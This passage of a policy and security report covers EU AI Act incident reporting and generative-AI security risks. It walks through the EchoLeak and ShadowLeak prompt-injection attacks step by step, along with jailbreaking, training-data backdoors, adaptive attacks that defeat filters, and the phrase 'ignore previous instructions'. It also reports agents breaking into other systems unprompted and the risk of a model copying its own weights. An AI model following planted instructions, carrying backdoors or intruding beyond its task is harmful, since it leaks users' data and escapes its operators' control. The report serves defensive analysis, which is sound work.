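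Logs of what the system did aren't enough to explain an incident. Sidhu and colleagues also want companies to record design changes, known risks, safeguards and who approved what, since the cause may be a bad decision rather than a technical fault. They warn that logging users' conversations raises privacy concerns, even when companies remove names. A company that deletes its logs after the six-month minimum protects its customers' privacy but may lose evidence of faults that surface later.

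Another company may hold much of the evidence. Article 25 will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies its AI model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. For incident reporting, it would be sensible to include advance notice of model updates, access to old versions, a contact who answers within a day, and a duty to pass on faults that other customers find. The Omnibus added breaches of this requirement to the list that carries the higher fines, but the requirement, like the rest of Chapter III's main duties, doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

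### A bank's loan assistant

Suppose a bank builds a loan assistant on a general-purpose model it rents from another company, and launches it in February 2028. The assistant reads each application, gives the applicant a credit score and drafts a recommendation, and a loan officer makes the decision. Credit scoring is a high-risk use. Because the bank put the system into service under its own name, it is the provider as well as the deployer.

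On Monday 3 April the model's developer releases an update. The assistant starts giving lower scores to applicants from two districts where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. On Monday 8 May the bank's complaints desk notices that 11 refused applicants live there. By Friday 12 May analysts have found that the approval rate in the two districts fell from 60 to 35 percent after the update, although applicants' incomes hadn't changed.

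| Who | What they can see | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | One refusal, and a notice that the bank uses AI | Nobody, but they can complain |
| Loan officer | Low scores with plausible reasons | The bank's incident team, if the bank has such a rule |
| Complaints desk and analysts | The pattern across districts and when it began | The bank's incident team, as above |
| The bank, as provider | All of the above, but not what changed inside the model | The national authority |
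| The model's developer | Its update and its own tests, but not who was refused a loan | The bank, if their contract requires it |

This would probably count as a large-scale infringement of fundamental rights, like the Commission's example of a credit-scoring system that excludes certain neighbourhoods. The report is due by Saturday 27 May, counting from the analysts' finding. An authority could argue that the bank was aware of the problem when the complaints desk saw the pattern, in which case the report would be due by Tuesday 23 May. If the bank used the assistant in three member states and the same thing happened in each, the incident would probably be a widespread infringement, and the deadline would be Sunday 14 May.

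The report goes to the national authority, normally the bank's financial supervisor. The AI Office isn't responsible, because the bank doesn't own the model and systems from financial institutions are an exception anyway. The bank probably doesn't have to file a DORA report, since its computers worked as they should, or a GDPR notice, since nobody's data leaked.

The bank can stop using the assistant straight away. Before going back to the model version from before 3 April, it should save the current set-up and tell the authority. It can go back only if the developer still offers that version, which is one reason to cover access to old versions in the contract.

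Neither Article 73 nor Article 26 requires the bank to tell the refused applicants that their scores were faulty, or to warn other banks that use the same model. The developer could warn them, but it knows about the problem only if the bank tells it. The developer's own duty to report to the AI Office applies only if the model is classified as having systemic risk. Otherwise, the other banks depend on the supervisor or the Commission to recognise a common cause.

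If the bank had bought a finished assistant from a software company, that company would be the provider. The bank would have to tell the company by 13 May, and then tell the authority. The company would also have to file its own report. Because it isn't a financial institution with equivalent duties under DORA, it would have to report every kind of serious incident, not only those about rights. If the seller were the model's developer, it would report to the AI Office, while the bank would still deal with its national authority.

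Whether the Act's duties apply also depends on the launch date. If the bank had introduced the assistant three months earlier, in November 2027, the duties would apply only after a significant change to its design. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as such a change. It is unclear whether a routine update like the one on 3 April would count, and the bank may not know that the developer has made one.

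## How do the security risks of generative models differ from older AI risks?

The early AI frameworks dealt mostly with failures that involve no attacker, like the one in the bank loan example. Security deals with people who make a system fail on purpose, and generative models give them more ways to do so.

Suppose a company uses a generative model to score CVs. At least four separate things could go wrong:

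- The model scores women lower than equally qualified men. Nobody has attacked it, and the company needs better data, better testing and human review.
- A thief enters the company's server through an unrepaired flaw and copies the CVs, or the company installs a software package that someone has tampered with. This could happen to any program, with or without AI.
- An applicant fills a CV with words that successful candidates tend to use, so the model overrates it. The same trick works on a traditional scoring model.
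- An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. A traditional scoring model can't fail in this way, because it has no means of taking orders from a CV.

The hidden sentence is an example from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In March 2025, NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. It excludes errors that involve no attacker, and it leaves break-ins to the computers a model runs on to ordinary cybersecurity. Singapore's 2024 framework similarly separates old threats from new ones.

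Someone can tamper with a downloadable model by hiding malicious code in its file or by training harmful behaviour into its weights. An ordinary security scan may find the malicious code, but harmful behaviour trained into the weights leaves no suspicious code to find. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to inspect weights the way programmers inspect open-source software.

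### Attacks that traditional AI already faced

Evasion is one of the three main types of attack on traditional AI, which NIST calls predictive AI. The attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. For example, a few stickers on a road sign can make a camera system mistake it for a different sign. Researchers had shown by 2004 that this could fool spam filters.

In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the data a model learns from. In a privacy attack, someone queries a trained model to learn about its training data or internal design. For example, an attacker might work out that a particular person's record was in a study of patients with a rare disease, which would reveal that person's diagnosis.

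Criminals use evasion, usually by crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to prosecutors, a New Jersey man later wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence, and found that attackers had altered 100 of them to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical methods common in the research literature.

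Poisoning is harder because the attacker has to influence the model's training. But around 2016 spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Both systems kept learning from what people sent them after release.

All three types of attack also work against generative models, but NIST adds a goal that attackers rarely had before, which is getting the model to do something its owner has forbidden. A credit-scoring model can only return a score, so it has no abilities to forbid. A general model may be able to write malicious software, and its developer trains it to refuse. Someone who gets past the refusal, which is called jailbreaking, can use the model to write that software, rather than just make it give a wrong answer.

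Jailbreaks keep working partly because a model's abilities usually extend further than its safety training. The developer can train it to refuse many dangerous requests, but it will still be able to follow some unusual requests that resemble none of them.

### Instructions and data in one channel

Prompt injection exploits the way language models receive text. Databases have had a similar problem for nearly 30 years.

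A carelessly programmed website may insert whatever a customer types in the name field directly into a database command. A "name" that contains command words can then copy or delete records. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language that most databases use. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database treats the name as data whatever it contains.

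A language model does not have a built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of text, and predicts what should come next. Developers can label a passage as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This usually works, but the label is only more text, and attackers look for wording that makes the model follow the instructions anyway.

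Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, where the user is the attacker, from indirect ones, where an outsider plants text in something the model will read. The applicant's hidden sentence is an indirect attack. The difference matters to the system's operator because the user is the suspect in a direct attack, but in an indirect one the user is often the victim and may have done nothing unusual.

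In an indirect attack, planted text can make a chatbot summarise a document wrongly, suppress a source, or stop using one of its tools. It can also make the chatbot send private information to the attacker. Researchers have described an email that makes an assistant forward the same instructions to everyone in the user's address book.

The AI Verify Foundation's warning about conventional filters applies here because, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways. If a company blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions", the next applicant can word the same instruction differently.

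### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of prompt injection in a widely used office product is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. The security company Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how it worked:

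1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. It contains instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were a business request to the employee.
2. Later the employee asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email. It puts confidential details into the web address of an image and includes that image in its answer.
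4. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically, as email programs and browsers commonly do. The request carries the confidential details to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to open an attachment or click on anything. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the answer didn't show that the email was the source of the problem. The employee might have noticed only a broken image.

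Microsoft had defences against most of these steps. A classifier checked for injected instructions, but this email didn't resemble the attacks it was meant to catch. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. A third control blocked the software from loading images from unknown sites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft service that the control allowed.

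Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. The details became public on 11 June, about five months after the discovery and well beyond the usual 90 days. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers, so under most of the definitions above, EchoLeak was a vulnerability and not an incident. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but this means that it worked on a real product, not that it had victims.

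*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. The agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its network. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

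### Why a passed test proves less

A generative model usually picks among several likely continuations, so it may refuse a malicious instruction one time and follow the same instruction the next.

Suppose a model obeys a certain planted instruction 1 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it ten times has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure, while an attacker who tries it 300 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The tester could run more trials, but only with wordings they have thought of.

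Vassilev and colleagues note that tests may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, money or luck could exploit. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour, even if training has made it rarer. The result doesn't show how hard the prompt would be to find, so testing is still worthwhile if it makes an attack require more time or money than most people have.

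Traditional models also have this problem to some extent. An image classifier can score well on thousands of ordinary photographs and still fail on one that an attacker has altered slightly. Researchers have repeatedly published defences against such images, only for others to break them. Randomness widens this existing gap between test results and security.

### Training data from the open web

Outsiders can tamper with a large language model's training data more easily than with the records a bank uses to train a credit-scoring model. They would have to get into the bank's systems to alter its records, but developers of large language models collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish. They collect far more than people could read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) might need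 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. Some published datasets are just lists of web addresses, so an attacker could buy an expired address and change what the next developer downloads.

Researchers worry most about backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker intended. Ordinary tests won't reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

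*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, to poison a model. Until recently, most researchers assumed so. This would make large models safer, because an attacker would have to control more data to reach the same share of a larger dataset. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

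Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document consisted of some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. At the old figure of 0.1 percent, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. One likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

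Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. The trigger then made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and the poison worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

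The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training given to commercial models. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in the language-switching models. The largest model was also small by 2026 standards.

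### What the 2026 studies add

Three studies from 2026 help to show how far the figure of 250 can be taken.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether planted text would reach a training dataset at all. They looked at comment sections on web pages, and simulated the whole process to avoid posting anything harmful. They found comments on 3.4 percent of a large sample of pages. When they substituted their own text for the comments, it survived conversion to plain text 71.9 percent of the time, and 5.5 percent of those pages then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that one attempt succeeds:

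0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would therefore have to try to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. This estimate probably understates the difficulty, because it counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, although many sites moderate comments. The comments were also much shorter than the poisoned documents in the earlier study, averaging 37.5 words compared with about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them might not have the same effect.

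*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. The researchers, most of them Anthropic fellows or staff, trained three models on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once.

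| Model size (parameters) | Trigger is an ordinary file path | Trigger is a rare string in a document |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived all the later training, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. The ordinary file path is the more worrying trigger, because a user's own request could contain it without the attacker doing anything more. The poisoned documents also looked harmless. The most effective ones stated, in the style of technical notes, that a certain situation called for a certain command.

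These results took about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1 percent of the training text, which is far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent in a matching run with the full amount. They tested the smaller amount only once, and didn't try it with the file path. A few hundred documents may be enough to plant a simple habit, but it would be wrong to quote that number for hijacking an agent.

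The studies also had conflicting results on model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues poisoned their models to favour one company over a rival. After later training, their smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one about ten times larger kept less than 15 percent. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different later training. Neither tested a model above 4 billion parameters, so it is hard to know which trend would apply to the most capable models.

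An attacker who just wants to make a model worse faces a different calculation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of quality on normal text depends on the poisoned share of the data. It roughly follows the formula

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. C and a vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. A backdoor probably escapes this rule because its trigger almost never appears in clean text, so the clean text teaches the model nothing that contradicts it. General damage has to compete with everything else the model reads.

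### Models that repeat what they have read

A language model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models have revealed email addresses in more than 8 percent of attempts, although they may attribute an address to the wrong person. Larger models tend to memorise more. Attackers can also extract more data if they already know something, such as the opening words of a document.

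Privacy attacks on traditional models usually reveal less than attacks on generative models, which may output private text directly. A classifier normally outputs a label or a number, so an attacker has to infer any private information. An attacker who queries a medical classifier, for example, may learn that someone's record was in the training data, and can sometimes reconstruct parts of the record with effort.

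Eliminating memorisation entirely isn't simple. Research on traditional models suggests that some memorisation is necessary for high accuracy, because a rare case may appear only once in the training data.

Generative systems can also leak information more directly. Companies often connect a model to internal documents so that it can answer questions about them. The system adds these documents to the prompt when someone asks a question, so it can leak their contents even if the model hasn't memorised them. In the hiring example, a system that puts several applicants' CVs into one prompt might reveal one applicant's salary in a summary about another.

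### Why weights are worth stealing

A stolen copy of a bank's credit-scoring model might help a competitor score that bank's customers, or help a fraudster design applications that pass. The weights of a general-purpose model are worth more to more people, because the same file can be used to write software, translate documents and answer questions about biology.

A developer can close a customer's account, limit the number of requests or watch for suspicious ones, but it cannot do any of this with a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. With the weights, a thief can retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Seeing the model's internals also makes it easier to design attacks, and because attacks designed on one model often work on others, a theft can make other products less secure.

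An attacker can try to steal a model in two ways. The first is to break into the developer's computers and copy the file, which is ordinary data theft and falls outside NIST's taxonomy. The second, called model extraction, is to send the model many questions and work out its contents from the answers. Extraction has long been used against small traditional models. Vassilev and colleagues cite findings that exact extraction is impossible, and that even building an equivalent model can take an impractical amount of computing. Researchers have nonetheless recovered one layer of commercial language models and some details of their design. A break-in is the more serious threat to a complete frontier model, and the defences against it are mostly those that protect any valuable file.

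### From a bad output to an action

An attacker may be able to hijack an agent with the same attack used on a chatbot, but the damage depends on which tools the agent has. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text also controls the tools, and to plan for the worst the attacker could do with them.

Traditional AI can also act without a human. A bank's scoring model may refuse loans automatically, and a spam filter deletes messages. These systems, however, choose from a short list of actions set in advance. An attacker who fools the spam filter can get a message delivered or deleted, but can't make the filter transfer money. A generative AI agent with command-line access can do almost anything its user's account allows, including things its designer never considered.

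Agents also feed the results of one step into the next, so a malicious page read early in a long task can affect everything the agent does afterwards. This makes the cause of a failure harder to trace, because the harmful action may come many steps after the text that prompted it.

### When the model is the intruder

In the attacks described so far, somebody attacks the model or uses it against its owner's wishes. A capable model can also attack other systems. In the simpler case, which NIST's 2024 profile covers, a human directs the model, which speeds up work that attackers already do.

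In the other version, an agent carries out an attack without being asked to. When a highly skilled agent with a goal and tools meets an obstacle, breaking through may be the quickest way to finish the task. This tendency led OpenAI's models to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and a milder form of it led to the Anthropic model's visa applications.

When a generative model breaks into another system without anyone intending it, the incident doesn't fit the usual division between accidents and attacks. The developer sees an accident because nobody wanted the model to do it, while the owner of the other system sees an intrusion, with the same stolen passwords or altered files as in a human attack. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy has no category for such incidents because it classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and can control. The federal guidance of October 2026 partly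 fills this gap with its category of "control incidents".

### How much of this is new?

One way to test whether a risk is new is to ask whether the remedy for the older problem would still work in principle. If it would, the risk has grown but hasn't changed in kind.

| Risk | Older counterpart | What has changed | New in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | SQL injection | Nobody knows how to separate instructions from data completely | Yes |
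| Jailbreaking | Fooling a spam filter | Success gives the attacker an ability | Partly |
| Poisoned training data | Poisoned spam filters | Anyone can publish text that a developer may collect | No, larger in scale |
| Leaks of training data | Working out who was in a dataset | The model may output the private text itself | Mostly larger in scale |
| Theft of weights | Theft of trade secrets | One file holds many abilities, without the safeguards | No, larger in scale |
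| Hijacked agents | Programs with too many permissions | Plain language can steer them | Only where injection is the cause |
| Models as intruders | Computer worms | The model chooses its own target and method | Yes |

These verdicts are debatable, especially the one on prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection, which suggests an old problem in a new setting. David C considers that comparison dangerous because it may lead security staff to expect a complete fix, which SQL injection has but prompt injection may never have. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that outsiders can always trick into misusing its authority.

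The practical disagreement is smaller than it seems, because NIST also writes that current defences don't stop every attack and that designers may have to assume some will succeed. The comparison with SQL injection explains the cause of these attacks quite well, but it is misleading about how to fix the problem.

EchoLeak is a better example for the sceptics. Reddy and Gujral present it as a new, AI-specific type of attack, though they also list its steps in a table under established web security categories, such as broken access control and insecure design. If Microsoft's software hadn't loaded images automatically, or if the trusted service had refused to fetch pages for strangers, the planted instructions would have leaked nothing unless a user clicked. On this view, EchoLeak was mostly a conventional engineering failure. But those weaknesses were of little use to the attacker until Copilot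 could read a stranger's email alongside the company's files and act on the email. Microsoft could fix the route EchoLeak used, but ShadowLeak achieved the same result by a different one.

People can also be confused deputies, tricked into misusing authority they have been given. Fraudsters have long persuaded office workers to send money or passwords by email, and employers respond by limiting what one person can approve. These workers resemble generative models more closely than a database does, which suggests that companies know more about the problem than claims that it is new imply. But employees differ in what they will believe, while thousands of companies may use the same model, and wording that works on one copy will often work on the rest.

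The case for treating poisoning as an old risk is stronger. The real-world attacks that NIST lists all involved systems that kept learning after release, and the experiments with web-scale data took place in laboratories. Developers can still check where data came from and screen it, as they did for spam filters, but now for trillions of words.

The older attacks are still a threat. NIST wrote in March 2025 that predictive models still dominated industrial use, and many companies now run predictive and generative models together. If the company in the hiring example replaces a traditional scoring tool with a generative one, applicants can still pad their CVs with the right keywords, and they can now also try giving the model instructions.

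## What security measures are required, and how well do they work?

Laws that require companies to secure their AI models mostly let the companies choose how. The broadest duty applies to the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. In the United States, state laws require the largest developers to publish their security practices and follow them, while federal guidance is voluntary for private companies.

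### Which duties are binding?

| Source | Who it covers | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 6 | Providers that have signed the Code | A stated security goal, and measures that meet it | No, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with Article 55 |
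| California's SB 53, with similar laws in New York and Illinois from 2027 | Large frontier developers | A published account of how they secure unreleased weights | Yes, including the company's own promises |
| NIST's guidance | Anyone who builds or uses AI | Advice on threats and controls | No |

Article 55, which Prighter's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, doesn't define "adequate". The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an online copy of part of the Act's preamble, lists the dangers a provider should consider, including leaks, theft, cyberattacks and people getting round a model's safety measures. A provider whose model is very easy to jailbreak might therefore be falling short on cybersecurity, although a recital only helps to interpret the law and creates no duty by itself.

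Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers only theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Each signatory must name the attackers it intends to keep out, including non-government outsiders and insiders. It then adopts the measures in the Code's appendix, or others that achieve the same objectives, and explains its choices to the AI Office.

The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would have little reason to steal the less capable model. As downloadable models improve, more closed models will qualify for this exemption. Article 55 has no such exemption, so a provider that stopped protecting an older model could still be breaking the Act.

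In California, according to Kodama and Chen, a large frontier developer's published framework must describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against tampering or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But the law sets no minimum standard, so a company that promises little is harder to fine. Customers and critics can at least compare the published frameworks.

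Under Article 15, the EU will also require cybersecurity for high-risk systems, including protection against poisoned training data where appropriate, but not before December 2027.

Much of NIST's guidance is unfinished. Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of their next taxonomy of attacks on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them (NIST, 2026). NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* will adapt its general cybersecurity framework to AI, but staff are still reviewing comments on a preliminary draft. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to select controls from an existing federal catalogue for five uses of AI. Two of the five concern agents and one concerns AI developers, but the only outline released so far is for predictive AI. A company that wants finished federal advice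 on containing agents has to rely mainly on the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October.

### Protecting the weights

The Code's measures cover the files that contain a model's weights, from storage to use. The company keeps a register of every device that holds a copy and sets alerts for copying to any other device. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into temporary memory when running the model.

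The last stage is the hardest to protect, because a computer can't normally run a model without decrypting it. The Code recommends confidential computing where appropriate. This uses special hardware to isolate the model's memory, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't easily read it. Companies can also limit how fast data leaves the system. If the weights are one terabyte and the only way out allows 5 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy everything, which gives the security team time to notice.

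Insiders can get past many of these controls, so the Code also calls for background checks and limits on how many people have direct access. It counts the model itself as a possible insider and requires signatories to run models in sealed environments to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights to an outside computer.

The Code names *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, as an example of guidance that companies can measure themselves against. In that report, Nevo and colleagues (2024) define five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop:

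| RAND level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the world's leading state hackers |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

The Code's minimum is roughly the third level. A signatory must also guard against any other attackers it expects. For a frontier developer, these should include foreign intelligence services, but the company first judges for itself which attackers to expect. Nevo and colleagues concluded that stopping the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

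There is little public evidence of how well developers protect their weights. Companies describe their measures to the AI Office in confidence, and a company that hasn't detected a theft can't be sure that none took place. Researchers know much more about defences against malicious prompts, because they can test many of these defences from outside the company.

### How well do filters and training work?

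A filter is usually a second, smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. An input filter checks what goes into the main model, including web pages and emails. An output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Developers can also train the main model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, is the most thorough public test of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. It examined twelve defences. The designers of most of them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had often tested against fixed lists of known attacks or with weak automated attacks.

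Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which a program tests different wordings against a defence and uses the responses to select and vary the most promising ones for the next round. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording (3 defences) | Marks or repeats the trusted instructions, or adds a protective one | Above 95% for all three |
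| Training (3) | Teaches the model to resist example attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | Flag suspicious text | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks (2) | Run a secret test that planted instructions should upset | 76% for one, or 95% if the attacker knew the method; the other failed in every case |

Against one of the trained models, 2 percent of a standard set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96 percent of the adaptive ones. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every one.

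These figures describe attackers who could try many times, with plenty of computing power and often with feedback that a real attacker wouldn't get, such as a filter's confidence score. They don't mean that a single malicious email has a 90 percent chance of working. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. They also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the tests differed.

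Filters failed partly because many successful attacks read like ordinary office procedures. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as part of a defence, since they are easy to install and stop some unskilled attackers. Training may also have more potential than the results suggest. It helped with image classifiers when researchers generated new attacks throughout training, though only against the kinds of attack they included.

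In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its own adaptive attacker, given 100 attempts at each scenario, succeeded about 1 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 working in a browser with extra safeguards. That is a large improvement on the twelve defences if the attackers were equally strong, but the published figures don't show whether they were. Anthropic described 1 percent as a meaningful risk.

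In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) proves that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. It doesn't rule out defences that make a successful adversarial prompt very hard to find.

NIST cites the proof as a reason to abandon "one and done" security. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), Vassilev would instead have testers search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails after each discovery, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack gets through.

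OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be completely solved. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also thinks it may never be fully fixed, and concludes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

### What a 99 percent filter lets through

Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of attacks and an attacker makes 500 attempts, each independent of the others. The filter stops them all with probability 0.99^500, so the chance that at least one gets through is

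1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993, or 99.3 percent

On average, five of the 500 attempts would get through. The attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. To keep the risk of any success below 1 percent over all 500, the filter would have to stop about 99.998 percent of attempts.

Filters trained on similar examples tend to miss similar attacks, which limits the benefit of adding a second filter that also stops 99 percent. If the two made unrelated mistakes, only one attempt in 10,000 would pass both, and the chance of a success in 500 attempts would fall to about 5 percent. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined.

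The attempts may not be independent either. If an attacker sends the same message 500 times to a filter that always gives the same answer, the chance of success is still only 1 percent, because the filter will block every copy or pass every copy. A competent attacker would vary the message and learn from each failure. Later attempts would then be more likely to succeed, and 99.3 percent could be too low.

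The 99 percent figure is uncertain because it usually comes from testing against known attacks. The study of twelve defences shows that such results are poor predictors of performance against new attacks.

Defenders can lower the risk of a successful attack by limiting the number of attempts. If the operator notices the failures and blocks the attacker after 20 tries, the chance of at least one success drops to about 18 percent. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Blocking is harder when the instructions arrive in emails from many addresses or on web pages that the attacker doesn't openly control.

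### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

When designers apply security by design to an agent, their most important decision is what it will be able to do once hijacked.

David C recommends that when a model reads something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An office assistant that opens a stranger's email would lose access to confidential files and to the tool for sending messages, because a stranger wouldn't be given access to either. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, which needed Copilot to handle an outsider's email and internal documents together, but it would also have stopped Copilot from answering harmless questions that required both.

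*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that aims to keep more of the usefulness by splitting the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. The other extracts facts from the untrusted documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that would send data where it shouldn't go.

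In a standard set of office tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. That is a modest loss for protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The guarantees cover actions but not the content of documents, so a planted sentence can still make a summary wrong. Someone also has to write sensible rules about where data may go.

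NIST, NSA and CISA apply the same approach to agents that misbehave without an attacker. They recommend an approved list of network addresses, a monitored gateway for all outside traffic, and computers that the company discards after one use. They also recommend that agents communicate with each other only through intended channels and that the company be able to shut them down quickly. The agencies tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in these controls often, so a forgotten open port that a human tester might overlook is a serious weakness.

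### Logs, forensic tools and MITRE ATLAS

When prevention fails, investigators need to reconstruct what the model read and did. David C suggests that operators consider keeping the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. If a planted instruction led the model to send out a stolen file, a log of tool calls alone would show the transfer but not the instruction.

Forensic tools for the model itself, which the AI Verify Foundation called for in 2024, are less developed. Scanners that look for malicious code miss backdoors in the weights, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a downloaded model is safe. To find a backdoor, an investigator may have to guess the input that triggers it.

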